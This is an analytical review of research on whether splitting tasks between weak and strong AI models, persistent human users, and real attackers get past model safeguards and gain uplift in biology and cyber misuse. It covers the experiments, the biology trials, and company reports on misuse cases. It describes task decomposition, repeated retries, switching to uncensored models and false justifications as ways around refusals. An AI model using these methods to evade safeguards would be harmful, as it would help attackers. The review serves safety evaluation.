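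The right baseline is therefore the weak model, as in the uplift formula in the first section. When Qwen2.5-7B divided the question, answered the parts and chose an option by itself, it scored between 28% and 33%, depending on how many parts it used. GPT-5 added between 12 and 23 points to that score, less than half the apparent gain when the baseline is direct questions.

The same baseline makes sense for other kinds of misuse. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) compares how much usable help different models give. A Llama model that has only 8 billion parameters and doesn't refuse requests had the highest predicted scores, above most of the safety-trained models. An attacker with such a model can already get most of the help the others would provide.

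The choice of questions also affects the result. The researchers kept a question only if weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. A weak model with a 40% chance of answering a question correctly will still fail at least four of five runs about a third of the time, so the filter keeps some questions that the model can sometimes answer. The filtering runs therefore understate the weak model's ability, and a fair comparison needs fresh runs. The fifty questions also can't show how often an attacker would need a strong model, because the researchers chose them as cases where one was needed.

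The answers marked as correct were those that three models, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, agreed on, rather than answers from experts. If all three share a mistake, GPT-5 gets credit for making the same one. Brown and colleagues found that models' scores on these questions closely follow their scores on other hard biology tests (a correlation of 0.94). This suggests that the questions measure knowledge of biology, although the scores also partly measure agreement with strong models.

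Two of those three models are also free to download. If they can answer the questions, an attacker could use one of them as the weak model instead of Qwen2.5-7B. Brown and colleagues ran this comparison with four larger open models, and the uplift from GPT-5 ranged from zero to 37 points. Llama 3.1 405B scored 34% alone and 71% with GPT-5, Qwen2.5-72B went from 68% to 78%, and Qwen3-235B scored 73% both ways.

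The largest of these gains, Llama 3.1 405B's, is the least convincing because the model scored poorly alone partly by refusing questions. An attacker can remove an open model's refusals with modest further training, which would probably shrink the gain. Qwen3-235B's 73% may be too high because a Qwen3 model helped set the answers. With Gemini 2.5 as the strong model, all four larger open models improved, by 12 to 47 points. The evidence therefore supports some uplift on these questions, but the size of that uplift depends at least as much on the attacker's weak model as on the strong one.

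The gains were also smaller on 15 computer security questions, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them in the first place.

### When splitting makes the answer worse

Splitting lowers accuracy on questions that a model is willing to answer, as the first section mentioned. Brown and colleagues found this on an older set of questions, with Mixtral 8x22B as the weak model and GPT-4.1 as the strong one. But on the fifty refused questions, the same pair became more accurate as the number of parts increased.

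The loss on the older questions makes sense, because the strong model is never given the whole problem and a weaker one has to produce the final answer. Splitting is worthwhile only when the strong model refuses enough whole questions to outweigh this loss. Suppose the strong model gets 90% right of the whole questions it answers, and splitting every question between the two models scores 60%. Asking the strong model directly would then score 81% if it refuses one question in ten, but only 9% if it refuses nine in ten.

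A persistent user can ask each question directly first and split only the ones the model refuses. If refused questions are no harder than the others, the user scores 87% on the questions the model answers directly and 63% on the ones they split. A test that splits every question can therefore understate what such a user achieves. However, the refused requests may draw the provider's attention.

### Separating the strong model from the software

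Weak models often work with supporting software that keeps notes, runs programs and recovers from errors. A tester who adds this software and a strong model at the same time can't tell which of them helped. *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, a September 2026 Microsoft study by Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, tested the two separately.

The cyber part of the study had four arms:

- the strong model with the whole task and only its provider's own safeguards
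- the strong model with an added instruction to refuse such tasks
- the weak model with the supporting software but no strong model
- the weak model with the same software and access to the strong model.

A task became a *candidate* if the strong model solved it within three attempts in the first arm and refused it in the second, and the weak model failed all three attempts in the third. The researchers fixed the list before running the fourth arm, then counted how many candidates the weak model solved within three attempts when it could consult the strong one.

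The researchers used two benchmarks with 43 usable tasks each. CyBench consists of security puzzles, and BountyBench consists of known flaws in real software. The strong models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The four weak models ran on the researchers' own machines and had no refusals. Each cell gives the number of candidates solved out of the total for that pair.

| Weak model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
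|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

These are shares of the tasks the weak model had failed, not of the whole benchmark. GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks in the first arm. Gemma-4-31B and its software solved 18 of those 32 without help, and consulting GPT-5.5 brought the total to 26. Consultation therefore closed more than half of the remaining gap, but Gemma and its software had solved most of the 26 tasks without it.

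Some of the recoveries may also come from extra attempts. If a weak model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each try, it fails three times in a row 51% of the time. Given three more tries with no help, it would succeed at least once 49% of the time. Russinovich and colleagues do not report rerunning the software-only arm on the candidates, which would have shown how large this effect was. Extra attempts could easily account for 2 recoveries out of 21. They are less likely to explain 7 out of 9, but they could have contributed.

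In the first arm, the strong models solved these tasks with their providers' safeguards in place, so an attacker with the same access could have asked for the whole solution without using a weak model. The tasks counted as "refused" only because the researchers added a stricter policy. Splitting often defeated that policy, but the experiment doesn't show that splitting adds anything to what people can already get from GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 on these benchmarks.

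### The biology scores

The providers' safeguards blocked so many direct requests about biological weapons that the researchers couldn't establish what the strong models could do. They compared quality scores instead. An expert wrote scoring guides for eight steps of a hypothetical attack. Gemma-4-31B produced all the answers, 25 per step in each arm, and Grok-4.3 marked each one out of 100.

Gemma alone averaged 62.3. With the supporting software it averaged 75.3, and when it could also consult GPT-5.5 it averaged 83.1. The software therefore accounted for 13.0 of the 20.8 points gained, and the strong model for the other 7.8. Consulting Grok-4.3 instead of GPT-5.5 gave the same average. Grok was also the judge, so it might have favoured answers it had helped to write, but the equal scores give no sign of this.

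GPT-5.5 scored zero when asked directly. Its contribution could therefore look like 83 points compared with its own direct answers, 21 points compared with the weak model alone, or 8 points compared with the weak model using the same software. Only the last comparison isolates the effect of access to GPT-5.5.

The software-only arm gave Gemma information about how the judge would score its answers, which it didn't have when working alone. Some of the software's 13-point gain may therefore come from covering the points the judge gave credit for. The arm with the strong model had the same information, so this doesn't affect the 7.8-point difference.

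The strong model's contribution also varied by step. On the step where it helped most, it added about 14 points with GPT-5.5 and 15 with Grok, but it added nothing measurable on another step that was closer to the use of a weapon. Gains tended to be larger on steps that overlap with ordinary biology and smaller on steps where GPT-5.5's filters blocked more requests. This fits the idea that splitting works worst when an essential part of the task has no ordinary use.

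A plan with a higher score wouldn't necessarily work. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) planted realistic mistakes in chemistry answers and found that a scoring guide based on technical keywords caught only 10.5% of them. It also gave expert-checked procedures about the same score as answers from a much weaker model. The Microsoft guides were more detailed than the keyword-based one, and an expert reviewed the final answers, but nobody tried the plans out. The researchers treat the scores as a measure of response quality, not of real-world success.

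### What makes a good weak model

The same strong model helped some weak models much more than others. The cleanest comparison is between the two Gemma models on CyBench. Both had failed the same 14 tasks without help. With GPT-5.5, the larger one solved eight of them and the smaller one solved none. GPT-5.5 helped the smaller model on only two other tasks, both of which the larger model had solved without help.

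Someone using Gemma-4-12B would have solved more tasks by switching to Gemma-4-31B, another weak model, than by getting help from GPT-5.5. Of the 32 tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve, Gemma-4-12B solved 11 with the software alone and 13 with GPT-5.5's help, while Gemma-4-31B solved 18 with no help.

A weak model's solo score doesn't reliably predict how well it will use a strong model, so a tester who picks the weak model with the best solo score could choose the wrong one. On BountyBench, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 tasks with the software alone and had nine candidate tasks left to try with GPT-5.5. Gemma then solved three of the nine, and Qwen solved none. In the 2024 experiments, Mistral 7B and Mixtral succeeded about equally often alone, at 24% and 25%, but with Claude 3 Opus they reached 50% and 31%.

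The records of one BountyBench task show how such differences can arise. Gemma-4-31B examined the program itself, asked for help with one obstacle at a time, tested each answer and kept what worked. It finished the task after three consultations. Muse-Glimmer-30B, almost the same size, consulted Claude Opus 4.8 18 to 27 times in each of three attempts and failed every time. It kept asking about files that Opus couldn't access but Muse could have opened, and it repeated questions Opus had already answered.

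This comparison covers only one task and two models that also differ in training, so it can't establish a general cause. But it does show that the number of questions an attacker asks a strong model is a poor measure of how much help the attacker gets. A person working with Muse might have noticed the loop after the second useless reply and opened the file. Tests that leave the weak model unsupervised don't include that kind of help.

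### Why an old model's risk can change

In the published version of their paper, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) follow developers' usual practice of calling a model safe for a task if it can't do it alone. They also consider calling a model safe if it always refuses to produce harmful text. By that second standard, a simple spell-checker would be unsafe because it will correct a threatening letter, but a powerful model could count as safe even if it supplied every difficult part of an attack. They conclude that safety depends on which models are available together and how they interact.

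A test result can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The invented figures at the start of this section could describe one unchanged strong model over three years. In the first year, attackers have only the poor weak model, and the strong one adds 25.5 points. In the second, someone releases the middling weak model, and the uplift triples to 76.5 points. In the third, someone releases the good weak model, and the uplift drops to 9.5 points.

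The attacker's success rate rises over the three years, from 27% to 81% to 85.5%. A low uplift in the third year means that removing the strong model would no longer help much, not that the world is safer than it was in the first. A tester who reports only the uplift would miss the rising success rate because the baseline has moved.

An old weak model can also become more dangerous when a new strong one appears. Kaunismaa and colleagues measured the gap between an older open model and an unrestricted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on harmful chemistry tasks. Harmless output from Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped the open model close about 39% of that gap, and output from the later Claude 4 Opus helped it close 71%. Developers can change the safeguards on a model they host, but they can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded. A single test before release can't measure what the open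 model will be able to do with the strong models its users have a year later.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Twenty weak models and ten strong ones make 200 pairs, and each new strong model adds twenty more. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing for as long as a model is available, because any release could create a dangerous new combination. In practice, testers would have to choose a few promising partners, and the results for Gemma and Qwen suggest trying more than one.

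Such tests would still be necessary if open models became as capable as the ones that companies host. Brown and colleagues point out that hosted models may still have faster hardware, better tools or access to private data. Suppose an attacker has an exact copy of a hosted model but can run it at only one token per second, while the company runs it at 100. A task that needs a million tokens would take more than eleven days on the attacker's machine and less than three hours on the company's. The attacker could still gain from sending the slow, harmless parts to the company and running the rest on their own machine.

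## Do people who persist for weeks gain more than the scores predict?

In most of the experiments so far, a program did the attacker's work. It followed a fixed routine and couldn't try something else when the routine failed. *Uplift trials* use people instead. Researchers assign some participants to work with AI and others to work without it, then compare what the two groups achieve.

The difference between the groups can be large even if people use the model badly. Suppose novices solve 10% of a set of problems without help, and a model solves 50% when given each problem word for word. If novices using the model solve 30%, the uplift is 20 percentage points, but they would have done better by copying the model's answers. Finding out whether people gain more than the scores predict requires comparing people who use the model both with people who have no AI and with the model working alone.

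The two main trials in biology, both with models from mid-2025, suggest that novices usually gain less than the scores predict. Novices gained a lot on computer tasks, though often less than they could have with those models. In a laboratory, any gain was too small for the trial to measure reliably.

### Hours at a computer

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 biology novices. Ten had non-scientific backgrounds and worked through written questions over two months, alternating between AI and ordinary web search. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one long coding task, with or without AI. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most question sets to 13 hours for a virology project. Participants with AI could use as many models as they liked, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

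Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI, rising from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers with and without AI.

The gains varied widely between tasks. On a test of practical skill with human pathogens, the average score rose from 10% to 41%. On one programming task it rose from 17% to 78%, while on another everyone in both groups scored zero. Novices with AI scored 28% on a virology test where expert virologists without AI scored 22%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had only 15 to 30, so some of the novices' lead may come from the extra time.

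Participants also submitted their best guess every half hour, which gives the most direct evidence on persistence. Scores on most of the tests rose as people kept working with AI, but barely moved without it. A trial that stopped after the first half hour would have underestimated what AI added. However, participants could stop once they felt they were no longer making progress, so the later averages may partly reflect who chose to continue.

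The 13-hour project was the exception. People with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group's scores also fell slightly over time. Everyone had received the key research paper at the start, so there was little left for AI to find. The project had only about 15 participants, so it is weak evidence about whether persisting for half a day helps.

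Developers run similar trials before release. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found notable uplift when novices used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The finding contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. But earlier such trials often had only 8 to 10 participants and usually covered one model at a time.

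### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran a much longer trial in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and several at once. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology.

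The trial had five tasks, all with low-risk materials. The success rates in the table come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit behind the trial. The figures for how many attempts people needed to succeed come from the paper.

| Task | Succeeded, internet only | Succeeded, with AI | Median attempts to succeed, internet only | Median attempts to succeed, with AI |
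|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 8 | 5 |
| Keeping human cells alive over several generations | 55% | 69% | 4 | 3 |
| Assembling pieces of DNA | 18% | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI achieved it, as did five of the 76 without. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

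Experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had forecast that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. That gain of 15 percentage points is well outside the trial's confidence interval, which runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 7. But the forecasters also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the results can't rule that out, because so few people succeeded in either group that even a large multiple would have added only a few successes. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

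The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17). Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Still, it suggests that AI helped people start tasks and get further into them, even when they didn't finish.

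AI's clearest benefit was speed. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. Half of the AI group had succeeded within 31 days, compared with 45 days for the internet group. In a trial with a deadline, faster work also means more people finish, so some of the 14-point difference in success on this task may come from people who would have succeeded without AI if they'd had a few more weeks.

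### When mistakes take days to show

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares these two trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The comparison is rough because the trials differ in participants, tasks and measures, but there are good reasons to expect such a gap.

One is that retries are slow. A programmer can often retry within a minute, but cells take days to grow, and participants who assembled DNA waited up to 24 hours to learn whether the sequence was right. In the table, people who succeeded at measuring liquids, which a machine can check quickly, typically needed five to eight attempts. People who succeeded at the three hardest tasks typically needed only two. These figures leave out everyone who failed, but they suggest few people got far by trying many times.

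Failures in a laboratory are also hard to interpret, and persistence helps less when each result could mean several things. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, describes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as part of ordinary laboratory work. Similarly, if a beginner's bread comes out flat, a model might suggest that the yeast was old, the water was too hot or the dough needed longer to rise. All three are plausible, and each takes most of a day to test, whereas someone whose spreadsheet gives the wrong total can check three explanations within minutes.

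A physical skill like handling cells is probably easier to learn from a video than from text. Both groups in the eight-week trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

But lack of physical skill can't fully explain the results. Growing cells takes careful handling, and the researchers had expected novices to find it difficult. More than half succeeded, and AI seemed to help more with this task than with any other. AI made no visible difference to assembling DNA, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones.

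A later analysis of the participants' conversations, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that the models often gave incorrect advice. For example, a mid-2025 model would recommend the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right. A novice is unlikely to notice a mistake that the model keeps repeating. The models' errors therefore explain some of the missing uplift, even though the models had scored well on biology tests.

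Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found a similar pattern among professional scientists, who use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Inexperience is therefore unlikely to fully explain the novices' results.

### What a person can add

Attackers who persist may gain more than the scores predict because they supply what a model lacks by deciding what to work on, checking the results and changing course after a failure. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary office work.

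Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, gave consultants data science problems that were outside their expertise and that ChatGPT couldn't solve by itself. Among the 573 participants, those with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it on all three tasks, so a person and a model together can make progress on problems that neither handles well alone. The ChatGPT group still did worse than professional data scientists, and afterwards was no better than the control group at answering technical questions without ChatGPT. An attacker might not care about learning the skills, but would then depend on continued access to the model.

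In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) tested 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. AI raised the apprentices' performance on tasks beyond their training by 26 to 31 percentage points, and the gains were generally larger for those who knew more about AI. Like Wiles and colleagues, Brosch and Langer's team studied computer work, where people can often see that something has gone wrong.

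The evidence that human direction matters in laboratory work comes from tests of AI agents, not from uplift trials. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge.

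If a single sentence can make that much difference, a person who knows what to say could get far more from a model than you would expect from its score. An experienced biologist might point out that a control experiment is missing, while a novice is unlikely to notice. Human direction may therefore add the most for experts, who needed the least help to begin with.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices clearly beat the models they were using on one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. People with AI scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone and 11% for the average model. The researchers suggest that working back and forth with a model is particularly useful on open-ended questions. However, some participants found questions from this test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The test also had only 18 questions, so the lead over the best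 model amounts to about one question, and it is hard to conclude much from that.

### What a person can lose

On most of the other tests, the person limited the score. Novices with AI scored 25% on a molecular biology test, about half the 49% that models scored alone. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions (unrelated to the similarly named test by Reilly and colleagues), novices with AI scored 42% and models alone scored 61%.

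Difficulty checking answers seems to have been a large part of the problem. When participants said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it. People who feel certain have no reason to try again, so false confidence can make them stop too early.

Most participants with AI tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. (The published percentages fit a total of 77, more than the number of people in the study, so they probably count the same person several times.) People who deferred more to the models tended to do better. That makes sense on a test where the models' answers are better than the user's, but deferring would be a mistake in a laboratory if the model's choice of DNA were wrong.

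Using several models doesn't solve this. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. At least one is right 84% of the time. But a novice who accepts the answer when the models agree, and otherwise picks one at random, is right only 60% of the time, the same as with one model. As with retries, the second model helps only if the person can tell which answer is better.

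A second model can also help when the first refuses. On the 13-hour virology project, two of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested without a human user refused most or all requests and scored zero on those. People with AI scored above the average model on this project, perhaps partly because they could switch to a model that would answer. No trial has tested this directly. In both biology trials, everyone in the AI group had access to several models, so they can't be compared with people who had only one.

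### Did asking more help?

People in the eight-week trial sent the models an average of 23 messages a day, or about one every ten minutes. They attended an average of 37 sessions, which makes about 850 messages per person. This is much more persistence than a single-query test allows for, but it didn't produce a measurable gain on the main outcome.

Heavier users didn't clearly do better than lighter ones either. Hong and colleagues tested whether people who exchanged more text with the models were more likely to succeed at growing cells. People who exchanged one standard deviation more text had 1.39 times the odds of success, but the 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between more use and better results, but the evidence is weak because the interval includes a large benefit as well as some harm. People who are stuck also tend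 to ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

Differences between participants seem to have mattered about as much as access to AI. On the same task, each additional standard deviation on a non-verbal reasoning test was associated with 1.91 times the odds of success, while the odds in the AI group were about 1.8 times those in the internet group. The reasoning result is only a correlation, and participants took the test at the end of the trial, but it suggests that the average for all novices is a poor guide to what the most able could do.

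The main outcome also shows signs of this. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the AI group would have completed all three core tasks. The actual figures were 7% and 5%. A few capable or committed people seem to have succeeded repeatedly, although only nine people are involved and those who dropped out early count as failing every task.

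The trial provides almost no evidence about whether AI helps people combine the tasks into one project. Participants did the tasks separately, and the researchers supplied the DNA for producing the virus, so nobody had to use what they had assembled earlier. A real project would stop if an early product was faulty. AI might help someone trace such a fault to its source, or it might add mistakes that only become visible weeks later.

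### Who the trials leave out

The laboratory trial probably underestimates, in some respects, what AI could do for a determined attacker. Its participants, mostly undergraduates, received an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing. They worked four hours a day, agreed not to study the subject at home, and couldn't ask another person for help. An attacker could work longer hours, read in the evenings and recruit someone with experience.

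In other ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, who would have to equip a laboratory, obtain the materials and divide the project into manageable tasks. The participants had all of this done for them. Laboratory skill is also only part of what an attack requires. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people would only about double.

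Eight weeks may also be too short to learn how to use the models well. Participants had four hours of training in using AI before the trial. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's co-authors, points out that a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together. People may be slow to learn what a model can do, and it can take other developers months to build tools that make it more useful. Still, between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that these models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

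Safeguards are another difference. Removing the biology filters made the laboratory trial a better test of capability, but it didn't remove the models' training to refuse. In the computer trial, 90% of participants with AI mentioned no difficulty getting past safeguards in their written responses. This doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that safeguards barely hinder misuse, because participants may have had difficulty they didn't mention, and many of their questions may not have triggered a refusal. Someone with an openly harmful goal might have had more difficulty.

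Experts may matter more than novices, but there is much less evidence about them. According to METR's post, trials with teams of experts working on new weapon designs would be considerably harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before, and the research itself could be dangerous. If the value of human direction depends on expertise, as *LabBench* hints, novice trials leave out the people who might gain the most from persistence.

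Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Much stronger models have appeared since. Better models should help most where the old ones gave bad advice. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right about the cause, a repeat of the trial with 2026 models should show a higher success rate for assembling DNA, where the 2025 models made no visible difference. The gain may be smaller for growing cells, where participants already had usable instructions and still needed a month of practice.

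## What do recorded cases of misuse show?

Unlike participants in uplift trials, who work on tasks that researchers set, real attackers choose their own goals and methods. We know about them from police investigations, AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned, and files that attackers left exposed online. These records are relevant to three separate claims: that attackers retry, split tasks and combine models; that this gets them past safeguards; and that they do more harm as a result than they otherwise could have.

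The records of AI misuse contain good evidence that people persist, retry and split tasks, and some evidence that they get what they want. They contain very little evidence that these methods made the difference, since someone who succeeded after many attempts might have got the same help with a simpler request.

### An hour of questions before an explosion

On 1 January 2025, US Army Special Forces soldier Matthew Livelsberger shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the truck exploded. Police found that he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, he looked into how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone without identifying himself. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump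 hotel* reports that he asked his questions over about an hour.

For the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), a reporter put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT, which answered 21 in detail and refused only the one about setting off the explosives. Most of a series of questions that together described an attack therefore got past the safeguards. But nothing in these accounts suggests that Livelsberger split up a larger request to avoid a refusal, and people planning anything tend to ask about one thing at a time.

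Experts disagreed about whether ChatGPT's answers mattered. Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that Livelsberger could have found everything elsewhere, and OpenAI said much the same. David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University pointed out that a chatbot spares its user the work of sorting through search results. Nearly a week after the explosion, investigators still didn't know what had set it off and thought it might have been the shot that killed Livelsberger, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT's answers affected the explosion.

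### Do attackers split, retry and combine?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of deliberate task splitting. In September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into computer networks. The group's software had Claude divide each attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and pass them to other copies of Claude.

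Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from examining a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operation used the same model to divide the task and carry out the parts, unlike the experiments that paired a weak model with a strong one.

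Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains the clearest record of retrying. An AI laboratory wanted Claude's hidden reasoning, which is useful for training a rival model. It sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different method. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory then used the successful methods in a larger operation. The average success rate across the 12,000 attempts would have made Claude look well protected despite these successes.

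Attackers also combine models, though usually because the models are good at different things. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that the company was increasingly banning people who seemed to use several models. One propaganda operation had ChatGPT write video prompts, apparently to use with other companies' models. The February 2026 edition repeats the observation. In an April 2026 case, a Chinese company ran a network of deceptive dating apps in which Claude wrote as the fake users, a smaller model suggested replies for paid workers, and a third model made pictures. None of these accounts suggests that the operators switched models to get around a refusal.

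Anthropic describes one case in which a developer turned to a second model because of refusals. The developer's platform gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The developer considered these customers sensitive to blocked requests, and built a fallback to a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

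People sometimes divide up work for reasons other than hiding it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes people applying for remote technology jobs under false identities, in a pattern consistent with known North Korean schemes. A core group used ChatGPT to automate CVs, while others, who were probably contractors, used it to complete applications. The group also sought people in the United States to receive company laptops. This looks like the division of labour in any business, so it is weak evidence that attackers split tasks to avoid refusals.

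### Does it get past safeguards?

An Iranian case comes closest to a direct comparison of whole and split requests. Someone building surveillance software used free Claude accounts. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into pieces across later sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the pieces, so the size of the effect is unknown.

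In a similar case reported by OpenAI, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests but supplied ordinary pieces of code, which the developer probably assembled elsewhere. Asking again can also work. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it gave guidance that named ten private citizens as targets.

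A group in northern Yemen used task splitting and persistence to develop guidance software for rockets. It spread the work over many sessions and gave several copies of Claude separate roles, such as writing code and reviewing it. Anthropic blocked many of the requests, but not all. When a test rocket apparently failed, the group returned within hours to ask Claude why.

Attackers often don't need to split a task. Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, analyzed attackers' prompt logs and reported in August 2026 that splitting work across sessions and files was effective, but so were simple, unverified assurances. Splitting adds nothing if an attacker could have got the same help by asking for the whole task with a false explanation.

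Cisco Talos's most elaborate example of task splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit that breaks into networks without supervision. It divides the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which has the full objective. The researchers found little or no sign of refusals, and the operators broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia. In another case, a model kept refusing through a long argument with an attacker, but this didn't stop the attack, because the attacker switched to an uncensored model that did the work quickly.

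Persistence does not always get past safeguards. Anthropic describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that the help they gave was mainly clerical.

### Did anyone do more harm than they could have otherwise?

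The table gives the known outcomes of six cases and the work that people still had to do.

| Case | Known outcome | Work people did |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion | Seven people with minor injuries, attacker dead | Bought the materials, loaded and drove the truck |
| Chinese espionage | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets | Chose targets, approved main steps |
| False job applications | Unknown | Applied for jobs, looked for people to host laptops |
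| Yemeni rocket | Test apparently failed | Directed the software work, fired the rocket |
| Dating apps | At least 25,000 people talked to fake users in two weeks | Made video calls, followed users on social media |
| One activist's attacks on European political organisations and their suppliers | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Chose targets, directed AI agents |

None of these cases has a baseline. To calculate uplift for the espionage campaign, we would need to know how many of the 30 targets the group could have broken into without Claude. The group was well resourced and relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download, so it could probably have broken into some of them. Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results, which reduced what they gained.

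OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the malware developers abilities they couldn't have got from public sources. This doesn't rule out uplift, because someone who could have done the same thing in a month may do more harm by doing it in a day. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, summarising a report by Google's threat intelligence group, likewise describes the current advantage as efficiency.

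The dating apps show how large such an advantage can be. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Matching that would take about 350 people, each sending one message a minute for eight hours every day. AI almost certainly made the deception bigger, although Anthropic doesn't report how much money the victims lost. But this is evidence about AI in general, and it doesn't establish that using three models instead of one made the deception worse.

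The activist in the table is perhaps the best candidate for real uplift. Anthropic says that campaigns like this would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This judgement comes from experienced investigators and may well be right, but nobody measured what this person could have done without AI.

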